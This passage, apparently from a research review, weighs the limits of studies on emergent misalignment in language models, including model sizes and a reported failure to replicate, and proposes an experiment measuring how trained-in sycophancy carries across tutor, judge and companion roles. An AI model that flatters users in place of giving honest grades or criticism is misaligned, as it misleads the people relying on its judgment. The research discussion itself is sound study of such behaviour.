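The models tested also limit these findings. Nadaf studied a single model with 14 billion weights, and most of the other models had between 7 and 70 billion. Costa and Vicente tested larger ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but these are far behind the models that companies now offer. Nadaf says that Schreiber and Goldstein reported in 2026 that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models.

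Of these traits, sycophancy matters most for ordinary roles, because a companion may slip into it and a tutor must avoid it. A more relevant experiment, which none of these studies ran, would train flattery into a companion, remove it, and measure at each stage the grades, criticism and comfort that the same model gives as tutor, judge and friend.
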